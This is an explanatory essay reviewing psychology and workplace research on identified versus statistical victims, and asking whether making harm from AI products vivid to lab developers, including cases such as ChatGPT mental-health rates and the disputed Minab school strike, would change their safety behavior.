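# Does Making Harm Vivid and Identifiable to Developers Change Safety Behavior in AI Labs?

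## How harm from AI reaches the people who build it

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, sell products that hundreds of millions of people use, and some of those people come to harm. The staff who train and test the models seldom meet the people harmed, and instead see incident counts, test scores and percentages on a dashboard. It is an open question whether this distance weakens their safety work, and whether seeing real victims more closely would change what they and their employers do. Psychologists have long studied a related question, often by asking people to give to charity, and other researchers have introduced workers in other occupations to the people their work affects. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this kind inside a leading AI lab, so any answer must rely on these related studies and on the public record of what labs have done.

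The distinction between identified and statistical victims comes from "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling on how governments should value policies that prevent deaths. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers would mail in their small change to save her. But if the same strangers heard that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts would get worse and slightly more patients would die preventable deaths, hardly anyone would give money. The girl is an identified victim, a particular person whose plight others already know about, while the future patients are statistical victims, known to donors only as part of a number or a probability. The supposed tendency to do more for identified victims is now called the identifiable victim effect, and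 experiments testing it have had mixed results. Being identified is different from being vivid, which depends on how concrete, detailed and emotionally striking a description is. A person can be identified without any such description.

Schelling himself relied on statistical thinking. As Banzhaf (2013) recounts in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, economists of the time had no agreed way to value a life, and Schelling got around the problem by asking what people would pay to lower a small risk to themselves. Suppose cleaner air in a city of one million cuts each resident's chance of an early death by one in 500,000. On average the policy saves two people, but no one can ever identify them, so a planner who waited for an identified victim would never clean the air.

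The history behind the essay is more directly relevant to people who build things. Around 1950, analysts at RAND, a research organization working for the US Air Force, compared over 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers for an attack on the Soviet Union. They gave aircrews' lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify them, and they recommended swarms of cheap propeller planes, many of which the Soviets would shoot down. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. In 1963 Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote a dissertation under Schelling, worked backward from the cost of an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber. He found that the Air Force had implicitly valued each pilot's life at a minimum of $1.17 million to $9 million, depending on the assumptions. Carlson suspected that the figures were so high partly because the generals had flown planes themselves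 and identified with the crews.

That is an early hint that people who can picture the victims decide differently from people who have only an objective function. It is only a hint because the commanders also preferred the newer jets that RAND had rejected using its model, and Carlson noted that better morale might justify the cost of an expensive ejection system.

Evidence about safety behavior, meaning what people or organizations do about harm, is easier to judge if we separate four levels: attention, effort, single decisions, and standing rules or resources. If an engineer reads about a user's breakdown and cannot stop thinking about it, her attention has changed. If she spends the next week writing extra tests, her effort has changed too. A manager who postpones a launch because of those tests has made a single decision. A company that from then on requires every model to pass them,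 or funds a permanent team to run them, has changed its standing rules or resources. Decisions and rules matter most for users, but they can easily change independently of attention and effort. Staff can be shaken and work late without delaying a release, and a company can adopt a rule on its lawyers' advice while its engineers feel no differently.

### From a conversation to a percentage

The most obvious reason a harmed user appears to developers as a statistic is the number of users. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes this figure to the company's chief executive. An employee who spent one second on each of those users would need about 25 years to get through them all.

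Privacy is another reason, and a legitimate one. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and few would want an engineer to read those conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, described Clio, a tool that has a model read them instead. Claude extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, software groups similar conversations together, and Claude then writes a short description of each group under instructions to leave out private details. Clio removes groups with too few users before an analyst sees the results. The analyst can learn that many people ask for help with a certain kind of problem, and can notice uses that nobody thought to look for. But Clio also removes the details that would turn a statistical victim into an identified one, and a harm that affected only three people might never appear.

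Harm to users reaches developers as a rate. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, after users' distress had become a public issue. OpenAI's staff wrote detailed guides, which they call taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. They then estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that 0.07% of 800 million users is about 560,000 people.

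An engineer can compare a rate like this with the rates of other problems. For example, 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, so that problem is roughly twice as common. She can also use rates to check whether a fix worked, which a single moving story can't show. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the share of replies that fell short of the guides by 65% in difficult mental health conversations.

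The engineer cannot tell from the 0.07% figure whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, made it better, or had no effect, since some people in any population of this size will have psychotic symptoms anyway. She also cannot tell whether the 560,000 are the same people each week, so the total over a year could be anywhere from about half a million to many millions. She does not learn who lost a job, who called a doctor, or who just went to bed. The 65% improvement is in how well the replies matched a guide, not in what happened to the people who read them, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

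The count is also uncertain. OpenAI explains in a footnote that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05% in a raw count, which is most of the published figure. Missed cases would make the count too low. The company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. A reader who pictures 560,000 people in crisis is therefore imagining something more definite than the evidence supports.

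Some of the people involved saw concrete cases, not only percentages. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, some by writing model answers, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to users in serious situations. OpenAI also built a set of long test conversations from real-world scenarios. However, many of the readers were outside experts, and a test conversation need not involve a real victim. The company also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models. This changed its standing rules, the hardest level to change, and OpenAI announced it alongside a set of rates. We can't tell from the announcement alone whether the rates prompted the change or whether letters, deaths and lawsuits had already done so.

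### Moral distance and many hands

The usual explanation for why it matters that an engineer sees a rate and not a person is moral distance, the idea that separation by space, organization or a chain of causes makes the people affected by a decision less present to whoever decides. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman gave the idea its classic form in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that our inhibitions against cruelty depend on closeness, so that we find it hard to hurt a person we can touch, easier to hurt one we see only from afar, and easiest to hurt someone we neither see nor hear. Bauman relied on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many volunteers obeyed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, but fewer obeyed when the victim was in the same room.

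Bauman also criticized bureaucracy, which he thought could dull the conscience even without physical distance. An official who handles one small step of a long process, and is judged on how well he does it, has little reason to ask what the whole process leads to. Writers on technology have since applied both parts of this argument to machines. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2013 that drones let pilots strike targets across the world but block the empathy that seeing a face would arouse. Amazon's automated system for rating delivery drivers, which could dismiss a driver by email, is a more everyday example. A supervisor who had to dismiss the driver in person might first have heard the driver's explanation, such as a broken gate or a wrong address.

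Moral distance differs from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people persuade themselves that a harmful act is acceptable. A disengaged engineer knows about the victim but has an excuse, while a distant one may not know that anyone was harmed. Showing a victim to an engineer who lacks that information may help, but an engineer who already has an excuse can use it again.

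Modern AI development involves a lot of bureaucratic distance because the work is split among many groups. One collects data, another trains the model, and others write the tests, tune the tone of the replies or build the app. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* says that potentially hundreds of practitioners contribute to a single product, with no real accountability for their individual choices. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. When a large group produces an outcome together, outsiders cannot easily tell who is responsible, and each member can plausibly deny responsibility. An engineer who is shown a harmed user might be deeply moved and still not know which part of the product, if any, she is responsible for fixing.

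Some evidence also suggests that developers already care about harm. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a paper on the professional identity of AI developers, draws on earlier studies that asked developers about their moral role. These developers felt responsible for more than their job descriptions covered, but they lacked a professional community that could scrutinize their choices, and many worked in places that made it hard to act on their convictions. If they are typical, making harm vivid would raise attention that is already fairly high, and the obstacle would instead be how decisions are made and what the rules allow. However, this evidence is self-reported, and people tend to overstate how conscientious they are.

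Distance from the people harmed also has merits. A judge who knows neither party is fairer than one who is the plaintiff's cousin, and written standards protect people whom nobody in the room likes. Similarly, a safety team that spent an afternoon with one man who became delusional after weeks of talking to a chatbot, but met nobody from the larger group who showed signs of suicidal planning, might well spend the next month on the wrong problem. This is a serious objection to replacing aggregate data entirely with individual cases, and it is close to Schelling's own reason for thinking in statistical lives.

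### When a customer stands in between

Contrary to what has been assumed so far, a lab often cannot observe its own product in use, because a customer has built the model into another system. The starkest known case is military.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children; some other reports count 123 children. In the first 24 hours of the campaign, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a military platform that was built by the software company Palantir and used Claude.

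Accounts differ on what Claude did there. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role, scanning and summarizing documents, and reports that language models are a long way from making targeting decisions.

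The cause of the strike is also disputed. Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry pointed to outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target because it had once belonged to a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians had fenced it off, painted it in bright colors and put in playgrounds. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts for missing these changes and think AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. By September, however, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were citing rushed targeting and excessive reliance on Maven alongside the old intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on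 Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also reported that the investigation had found AI-assisted targeting to be a contributing cause. As of November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings. Old intelligence is a common element in these accounts, but Claude's part, if it had one, remains unknown.

Anthropic did not know either. In an interview that The Next Web reported on June 10, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said of the military's use of Claude, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He added that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that a company that does not know how its model was used cannot know whether anyone followed that principle. The objection seems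 right about this strike, because Amodei could know that the procedure required human approval but not whether the person who approved the target had time to look at it.

The school's name and the approximate number of dead children were public, so the harm at Minab was vivid. Anthropic's staff could read about the victims but could not find out whether anything they had built contributed to the deaths, because the customer held the record of what the model did. OpenAI's engineers had the opposite problem, since they could study their model's replies in detail but knew almost nothing about the people who received them. A story about a victim gives an engineer something to fix only if it comes with a record of what the model did.

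Secrecy makes it especially hard for a lab to see the harm from military uses of its model, but ordinary commercial uses present the same problem to a lesser degree. If an insurer builds a claims tool on a lab's model, the lab may be able to see the requests and replies, but it will not see the patient who receives a refusal letter.

Information could also get lost on the customer's side. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the Minab site years before the strike, but no one acted on the note and the military's systems did not share data with one another, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one checks the result afterward, whether a person or a machine made the decision. He also said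 that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. If so, the person who most needs to see the victim may be the customer who orders the system, since a lab's engineers mostly build what customers request.

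## What psychology has found about identified and statistical victims

Most of what psychologists know about identified and statistical victims comes from experiments in which people decide whether to give away a few dollars. Early experiments found that people gave more to an identified victim, but larger ones in recent years have mostly found no difference. This research has also found that many people avoid learning how their choices affect others, and that they then behave more selfishly. That finding has held up better and may matter more for AI labs.

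### The founding experiments

Identifying a victim usually means revealing something about her, such as her age or her face, and people may respond to that detail rather than to the fact that she is a particular person. To separate these, Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, revealed nothing about the victim and varied only whether she had already been chosen.

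Their first experiment used 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University, who came in groups of ten. Each student received $10 in tokens, and then half of the group lost theirs by drawing a card from a bag. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they knew only by a number. In some groups they drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and in others they drew it afterward. Students who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it afterward. Similar shares of the two groups gave nothing (15% and 19%), but 46% of those who drew the number first gave at least half of their money, compared with 19% of the others.

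For the second experiment, the researchers went to public places around Pittsburgh, including the airport. They paid 234 people $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity that described four needy families. In one version, Habitat had already chosen which family would get a house, and in the other it would choose later. Participants never learned which family it was. They gave $2.93 on average when Habitat had already chosen, and 70% gave something, compared with $2.33 and 57% when it had not.

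This evidence is weak by today's standards. The differences in Pittsburgh only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, which chance alone would cross one time in 20 if identification made no difference. In the student experiment, the researchers assigned whole groups to one version or the other, so they had far fewer than 76 independent comparisons.

In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked whether the effect extends to groups. Over a hundred students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem read about either one or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug to survive. Some students also saw names, ages and a picture. Identifying the single child considerably raised how much students were willing to give, but identifying the eight children had essentially no effect. Students also reported the most distress after reading about the single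 identified child.

The same pair collected real contributions in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005). People gave more to one identified child than to an identified group when they saw only one of the two requests. When they had to choose between the child and the group, the preference reversed. If that holds for developers, a safety team will judge one user's case differently when comparing it with the needs of a larger group than when seeing it alone.

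In a series of field experiments, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2007) taught some people that donors treat identified and statistical victims differently, to test whether knowing about this bias would lead them to correct it. Those people gave less to the identified victim and no more to statistical victims, so total giving fell.

Adding statistics to a personal story also seemed to reduce donations. According to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, donors in the 2007 experiments gave an average of $2.38 to an identified victim, $1.14 to statistical victims, and $1.43 when they saw the identified victim together with the statistics. Donors nudged to rely on their feelings gave an identified victim 96% more than donors nudged to think analytically, while giving to statistical victims barely changed. These results would be discouraging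 for AI labs if they carried over, since engineers think analytically at work and would usually see a user's story next to a dashboard of statistics.

### Larger studies find little or nothing

In the meta-analysis *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled the results of 41 studies and found an effect of r = .05. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If one group of donors read about an identified victim and an equally large group read about statistical victims, an r of .05 would mean that roughly 52.5% of the first group and 47.5% of the second gave more than the median donor. If identification made no difference, half of each group would. This difference would matter to a charity that writes to a million people, but it would be too small to notice in a team of 30 engineers.

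Lee and Feeley also found that the effect was reliable mainly with a single victim, or when the request showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for needing help. Few of the people harmed by chatbots fit that description. Many are adults, their cases often reach a lab without a photograph, and some engineers will think a man who talked to a chatbot all night for weeks should have known better.

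Even .05 may be too high because of publication bias. Journals are more likely to accept experiments that find an effect, so the average of the published results is too large. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that tries to correct for this bias, and estimated r = 0.002, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.004.

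They also reported a Bayes factor of 14.93 in favor of no effect, which means the published results were about 15 times as likely if the effect doesn't exist as if it does. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should end up about 94% sure that there is no effect.

Maier and colleagues repeated parts of the 2007 work with hypothetical donations and found no effect of identification. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 2007 study and classes it as a failure. At the upper end of the replication's margin of error, identification would explain 0.3% of the variation in donations (an r of about .05). An effect as large as the one in 2007 is therefore very unlikely, but this replication alone can't rule out the small effect that Lee and Feeley found.

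In a second replication, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated the study of sick children. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions announced in advance. Participants read about one child or eight and imagined that they had $5 to give. On average, participants offered about $3 regardless of how many children there were or whether they were identified. Participants' distress and sympathy did not differ across these conditions either.

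Participants did offer less, and felt less, when the children were identified as Russian. When people learn who a victim is, they also learn whether the victim belongs to their own group. Staff at a San Francisco lab with users in 150 countries might therefore be moved less by some identified victims than by a statistic.

### Replies to the failed replications

The most obvious weakness of both replications is that participants only imagined giving money, while the experiments of 2003 and 2007 used real cash. *Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2024) reports a large test with real donations. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. Across two studies, 3,671 participants each chose whether to keep 60 pence while a real child in poverty got 10, or to keep 50 pence while the child also got 50.

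In the first study, 93% of participants chose the equal split when the researchers had already picked the child, and 92% did when they had not. In the second, 91% of those who saw the child's photograph and learned the child's name, age, gender and nationality chose the equal split, compared with 93% of those given none of this information. Identifying the child could hardly have raised these rates, because more than nine in ten people were already generous to an unidentified child. The choice was also much easier than most safety decisions, since giving up 10 pence brought the child an extra 40 pence.

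A field experiment with real donations gave mixed results. Al-Ubaydli and Yeomans (2014), in *Do people donate more when they perceive a single beneficiary*, worked with a Chicago nonprofit whose volunteers help low-income people with their tax returns. Callers asked 1,691 volunteers for money on behalf of the organization in general, a named client, or a named client whom that volunteer had personally helped. Staff made similar requests to clients, using the names of volunteers. Naming one person seemed to raise giving among volunteers but lowered it among clients. Naming someone the donor had met did not raise giving more than naming a stranger, and if anything lowered it. Only about 2% of volunteers and under 1% of clients gave anything, so these estimates are rough. Still, this is one of the few charity studies in which donors had met the person named, as a developer might meet a harmed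 user.

Biases in giving do show up in online samples, which weakens another possible criticism of the failed replications, that people who fill in surveys for small payments may not feel much about anything. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, recruited 1,403 Americans from the platform that Majumder and colleagues had used and confirmed several older findings, such as a preference for helping one's own group and a dislike of charities that seem wasteful. Feldman is also an author of both failed replications, so this support for their methods is not fully independent.

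The complaint about changed materials is a little stronger. Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum, while Majumder and colleagues capped the gift at $5. About 36% of participants in one condition offered the maximum, so the cap could have hidden a real difference. The replication also used a slightly distorted version of the original pictures. Majumder and colleagues answer that if the effect depends on one particular set of pictures, it has little practical importance. That seems right for AI labs, which can't select victims whose pictures produce the effect.

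Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticizes the general method that Maier and colleagues used in their reanalysis. By default, the method starts with even odds that the average effect is exactly zero and treats small effects as more likely than large ones. When the data are weak, these assumptions can shrink the estimate of a true effect of .20 first to .10 and then to .05.

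It would take nearly a million participants to narrow r to between 0 and 0.004 by sampling alone, and one of the largest studies in the meta-analysis had 12,802. Most of the apparent precision must therefore come from the method, which suggests that its assumptions mattered here. But that study found an r of just 0.004 without any correction, so the evidence for a tiny effect doesn't depend on the disputed statistics.

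Replication Index adds that an average effect near zero can hide effects that are positive in some settings and negative in others. The Chicago experiment may be an example. *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly* reports another, in which describing a cause concretely rather than abstractly increased helping among people who value loyalty highly and reduced it among people who don't. A moving story might therefore have opposite effects on two members of the same safety team.

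*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes the most recent review, which René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam published in July. About 60% of replications in research on giving reached the same conclusion as the original study, but Bekkers and colleagues listed the identifiable victim effect among the findings that failed to replicate. A related technique called unit asking did replicate. Fundraisers who use it have donors consider helping one person before asking how many they want to help. A lab could easily adapt this by asking a team what it would do for one user in crisis before revealing how many there are.

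The best defense of the identifiable victim effect is that the experiments tested a very weak form of identification. Participants drew a number, or saw a name, a picture and a few lines of text. Nobody read months of a stranger's conversations or spent an hour with a bereaved parent, so the failure of weak identification is little evidence about whether such vivid exposure would work.

But if only rich exposure works, the charity experiments no longer support the idea that labs should identify victims to their staff, because the 2003 claim was that identification works even with no detail. More detail may not be enough either. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025) reports that short exercises could make people less empathetic but not more so. In one of its experiments, participants read four testimonies based on the real stories of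 Syrian refugees. Identifying a victim with little or no detail therefore probably has an effect close to zero, while these studies leave open whether long and detailed exposure works.

### Sympathy, impact and numbers

If identified victims do sometimes get more help, the usual explanation is sympathy. One person is easier to imagine than many, and imagining her arouses feelings that lead people to help. The distress of Kogut and Ritov's students fits this account. However, when Small and Loewenstein looked for the mechanism by showing the Habitat letters to another 42 students, those who read about an already chosen family felt no more sympathy or responsibility than the others. The researchers note that these students were only imagining a donation, which may have dulled their feelings.

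Another explanation is perceived impact, meaning that people help when they expect their help to make a noticeable difference. Small and Loewenstein describe a 1997 study in which Karen Jenni and Loewenstein compared four possible causes of the effect. The study found weak support for vividness, the certainty of the harm, and whether it had already happened, but strong support for the share of the endangered group that an action would save. People regard a disease that kills 100 out of 100 people as a calamity, but are much less disturbed if it kills 100 people spread across a country. An identified victim forms a group of one, so saving her saves the whole group.

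If this is right, a percentage is an especially poor way to motivate people. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% describes the affected users as a tiny part of a very large group. The same estimate written as 560,000 people, or as all the users in some smaller group at special risk, might motivate people more, even without names or faces. The review by Bekkers and colleagues offers some evidence that impact matters, since it found that donors reliably give more when their gift is more likely to push a campaign over its target. Similarly, an engineer may do more about a case if she can see which change to the model would have prevented it.

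Compassion fade is the claim that feeling and helping decline as the number of victims grows. If the effect were strong, a lab would do less about a problem after learning how common it was. Recent evidence doesn't show this decline. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) found that 1,177 Americans felt more compassion for eight children in Darfur than for one. Participants in the replication by Majumder and colleagues felt about the same for one child as for eight. Feeling the same for eight dying children as for one is still out of proportion to the problem, which suggests that feelings are a poor guide to how much effort a problem deserves.

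### How exposure can backfire

Showing people a victim could also make things worse. In 2011 the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed that people suppress their feelings when they expect helping to be costly. They had 120 participants read about one child or eight children in Darfur, and told some of them in advance that they would be asked how much they would donate. Participants who expected this request felt less compassion for eight children than for one, while those who didn't expect it felt more for eight. If developers react the same way, a story about harmed users would have the least effect on the people who would have to delay a launch because of it.

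Hagman and colleagues repeated this experiment with nearly ten times as many participants and did not find the pattern. Participants felt more compassion for eight children whether or not the researchers had warned them about a donation request. But the warning did not reliably control what people expected, a flaw the original experiment probably shared. A third of those who were warned said they had not expected the request, and more than half of those who were not warned expected it anyway, presumably because pictures of suffering children usually come with an appeal for money. When Hagman and colleagues sorted participants by what they had actually expected, those who expected a request felt slightly more compassion rather than less.

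Hagman's team was not neutral, since it includes Paul Slovic, who is known for the rival theory that people lack the capacity to feel for large numbers. But the team's results don't fit that theory well either. Cameron and Payne also ran two experiments that Hagman's team did not repeat. For now, the idea that people numb themselves to avoid a burden is plausible but poorly supported.

There is much better evidence that people avoid making a sacrifice by not finding out whether one is needed. In another version of Vu and colleagues' experiment, participants knew what they would earn from each option but not what the child would get. The option that paid them more had an even chance of also being better for the child. They could find out with a free click, but more than half chose not to. When their interests conflicted with the child's, the share who chose the generous option fell from over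 90% to about 60%. Identifying the child made no significant difference to how many people looked.

People who clicked to see the information chose the generous option 95% to 98% of the time, compared with 26% to 39% for those who didn't click. When the information appeared automatically, 91% to 93% of people chose the generous option.

These results are probably the most useful in this literature for an AI lab. A lab that posts accounts of harmed users in an optional channel will mostly reach the staff who would have acted anyway. Showing the consequences of a decision to everyone who has to make it may change how some of the other staff act, possibly even without a name or a photograph. But a launch review is very different from a choice over a few pence, and an employee who has to look at a report can still skim it.

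People may also respond to a victim by deciding that the victim is not like them. According to the psychologist Melvin Lerner's just-world theory, people need to believe that everyone gets what they deserve. An innocent victim threatens this belief. People can protect it by blaming the victim or, more subtly, by seeing the victim as part of a different world from their own.

Dawtry, Callan and colleagues tested the subtler response in 12 studies (*Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality*, 2026). Participants read, for example, about Frankie, whom a drunk driver had hit at a crossing. In one version the driver went to prison, and in the other the police never found him. Participants then moved the word "You" closer to or farther from Frankie's name on a screen to show how similar they felt their values were to Frankie's. They placed themselves about half a step farther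 away on a seven-position scale when the driver had escaped punishment, although Frankie had done the same thing in both versions.

In a later study with 900 participants, people kept more distance from a man whose bank never recovered his stolen savings than from one who got his money back. Blame did not explain the pattern. In a further study, the distancing was strongest for the traits participants considered most typical of themselves.

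Unresolved injustices produced the most distance in these studies, and a lab's unresolved cases are of this kind. An engineer who reads about a user's breakdown might conclude that only a very unusual person would talk to a chatbot like that, and then see less need to change the product. Presenting the case with a remedy might reduce this reaction, but it might also suggest that the problem is over. However, Dawtry and colleagues measured where participants put a word on a screen, not whether they helped anyone less. They also used mostly invented victims and did not test the effect in the field.

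Any lab that regularly reviews cases also faces a risk from repetition. *Morality in the anthropocene* cites evidence that people who repeatedly see the same information about a wrong later judge it less unethical than one they haven't seen before. By the tenth similar transcript, a reviewer may feel that such conversations are normal, whereas a count of cases stays the same however familiar they become.

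### Why donors are a poor model for developers

A donor can help the victim in a charity appeal, or people like her, but an engineer can rarely help the user whose case she reads, because the harm has already happened. Improving the model protects future users, who are statistical victims. Sympathy for one person could lead a lab to apologize to the family or pay compensation without changing the model. Even the original charity experiments, which found more help for the identified victim, did not show that the extra concern extended to anyone else.

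The experiments also measure one quick, private decision about giving a small sum, which participants could make without anyone else's permission. At most, they are evidence about attention and single decisions. They can't show whether someone would keep up an effort for months, argue with a manager or change a company's rules.

The biggest difference between donors and developers is responsibility. The travelers at Pittsburgh's airport had not made anyone homeless, while a developer may have trained the model that encouraged a user's delusion. This could make her respond more strongly than a donor would. In the experiments by Vu and colleagues, people who felt more responsible for the child or were more prone to guilt chose the generous option more often. But they answered the questions about responsibility and guilt after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to match their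 choice.

A developer who may be responsible for a harm also has reasons to ignore it that a donor doesn't have. Her reputation may suffer, her team may miss its launch date, and her employer may be sued. Lee and Feeley found the effect most reliable for victims who bore little responsibility for their need, and a developer who may share the blame has a motive to conclude that the user was mostly responsible. Small and Loewenstein suggested that people may feel more anger toward a particular wrongdoer than toward an unspecified one. When a developer reads about a harmed user, the wrongdoer may be the developer herself. We can't predict her reaction from charity experiments, because their participants hadn't harmed the victims.

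## What happens when workers meet the people their work affects

Some researchers have tested how workers behave after meeting the people their work affects, reading about them or seeing their faces. They measured phone calls, hand washing and medical reports over weeks, which is closer to an engineer's effort than a single donation is. Most found that workers did more. However, the largest effects come from small studies, many by one organizational psychologist, Adam Grant. The workers also mostly met or read about people they had helped, which is very different from meeting someone they had harmed.

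### Ten minutes with a scholarship student

Grant's best-known experiment took place in a university fundraising office, where paid callers phoned alumni to ask for donations. Much of the money went to scholarships, but the callers never met the students who received them. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) arranged for 17 of the 39 callers to meet a scholarship student. A manager called them into the break room in small groups and gave them a one-page letter in which the student described what his scholarship had done for him. They read it for five minutes, and then the student came in and spent about five minutes answering questions about his classes and his plans after college.

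Another 12 callers read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, and the remaining 10 worked as usual. The office recorded each caller's phone time and donations for a week before the experiment and a week one month after it.

| Group | Callers | Minutes on the phone in a week, before and after | Donations in a week, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letter and met the student | 17 | 108, then 261 | $186, then $503 |
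| Read and discussed the letter | 12 | 143, then 147 | $252, then $254 |
| Neither | 10 | 120, then 179 | $232, then $261 |

After the meeting, the callers who met the student spent 142% more time on the phone and raised 171% more money. The amount they raised per minute rose from about $1.73 to $1.93, so most of the increase came from the extra time they spent calling, not from being more persuasive. Callers who only read the letter did not improve.

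There are several reasons to doubt that the true effect is this large. The tests of change in phone time cover only 16 callers who met the student, eight who read the letter and nine who did neither. Which callers met him depended on who was working when he was free, so any difference between shifts could have affected the results. The callers who met him also had the lowest averages beforehand, and a group that starts low by chance tends to improve anyway. All of them met the same student, whom the manager described as extremely kind and appreciative.

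The results for the ten callers who neither received a letter nor met the student are also puzzling. Their phone time rose by 49%, just short of statistical significance, and a month after the experiment it did not differ reliably from that of the callers who had met the student. The two groups differed more clearly in donations.

Written stories can also improve performance, so a lab might not have to bring harmed users into the building. In *The significance of task significance* (2008), Grant had callers read stories from scholarship students without meeting them. Their performance rose compared with their own earlier results and with two other groups of callers. The letter's failure in the 2007 experiment doesn't rule this out, because the story may have been weak, or 12 readers may have been too few for an effect to show up. Meeting someone could still work better than reading about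 them, but these experiments don't show by how much.

Two laboratory experiments in the 2007 paper tested what contact adds. In the first, 30 students edited job application letters for "Eric", who was really working for the researchers, and could stop whenever they wanted. All of them received a form with Eric's name, his photograph and a handwritten note about his trouble paying for college and rent. Some had also made small talk with him for about four minutes outside the room, and they edited for 31 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the others. Both groups knew his name, face and story, so the conversation must have added something more. Students who had talked to Eric also felt that they were making more of a difference to him, and this feeling statistically accounted for much of the extra time.

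In the second, with 119 students, Eric knocked on the door, handed over a form and left without smiling or speaking. Seeing him raised the average editing time from about 26 minutes to 30 when his note described money trouble, but made no difference when he only wanted extra spending money. This suggests, encouragingly for labs, that the person a worker meets doesn't have to be charming or grateful. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers measured how long students edited, not how much the letters improved.

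Grant has repeated the call-center result several times. According to Grant, Fried and Juillerat (2012), the later experiments used different callers, students and measures of performance, and managers rather than researchers ran some of the sessions. In one experiment, weekly donations rose fivefold after callers heard a single recipient's story. An effect that large seems unlikely to be typical, and small samples are prone to extreme results. Several successes are better evidence than one, but replications by researchers with no stake in the idea would be stronger evidence. Contact also doesn't always help. In the Chicago fundraising experiment described earlier, volunteers gave no more on behalf of a client they had personally helped than on behalf of a stranger.

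### Reminders for lifeguards and hospital staff

Grant's 2008 paper also includes an experiment on lifeguards, whose job, like that of a safety team, is to prevent harm. Lifeguards who read stories about rescues became more dedicated to their job and more helpful to others. The stories seem to have worked by making lifeguards feel that their work mattered to other people and that other people valued it. This is some evidence that stories can increase effort in safety work. But a lifeguard can become more dedicated and helpful without watching the water more closely, and the experiment can't show whether swimmers were safer.

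In a third experiment, the effect on newly hired callers depended on how conscientious they were and how much they cared about helping others. This also suggests that the same story can affect colleagues differently.

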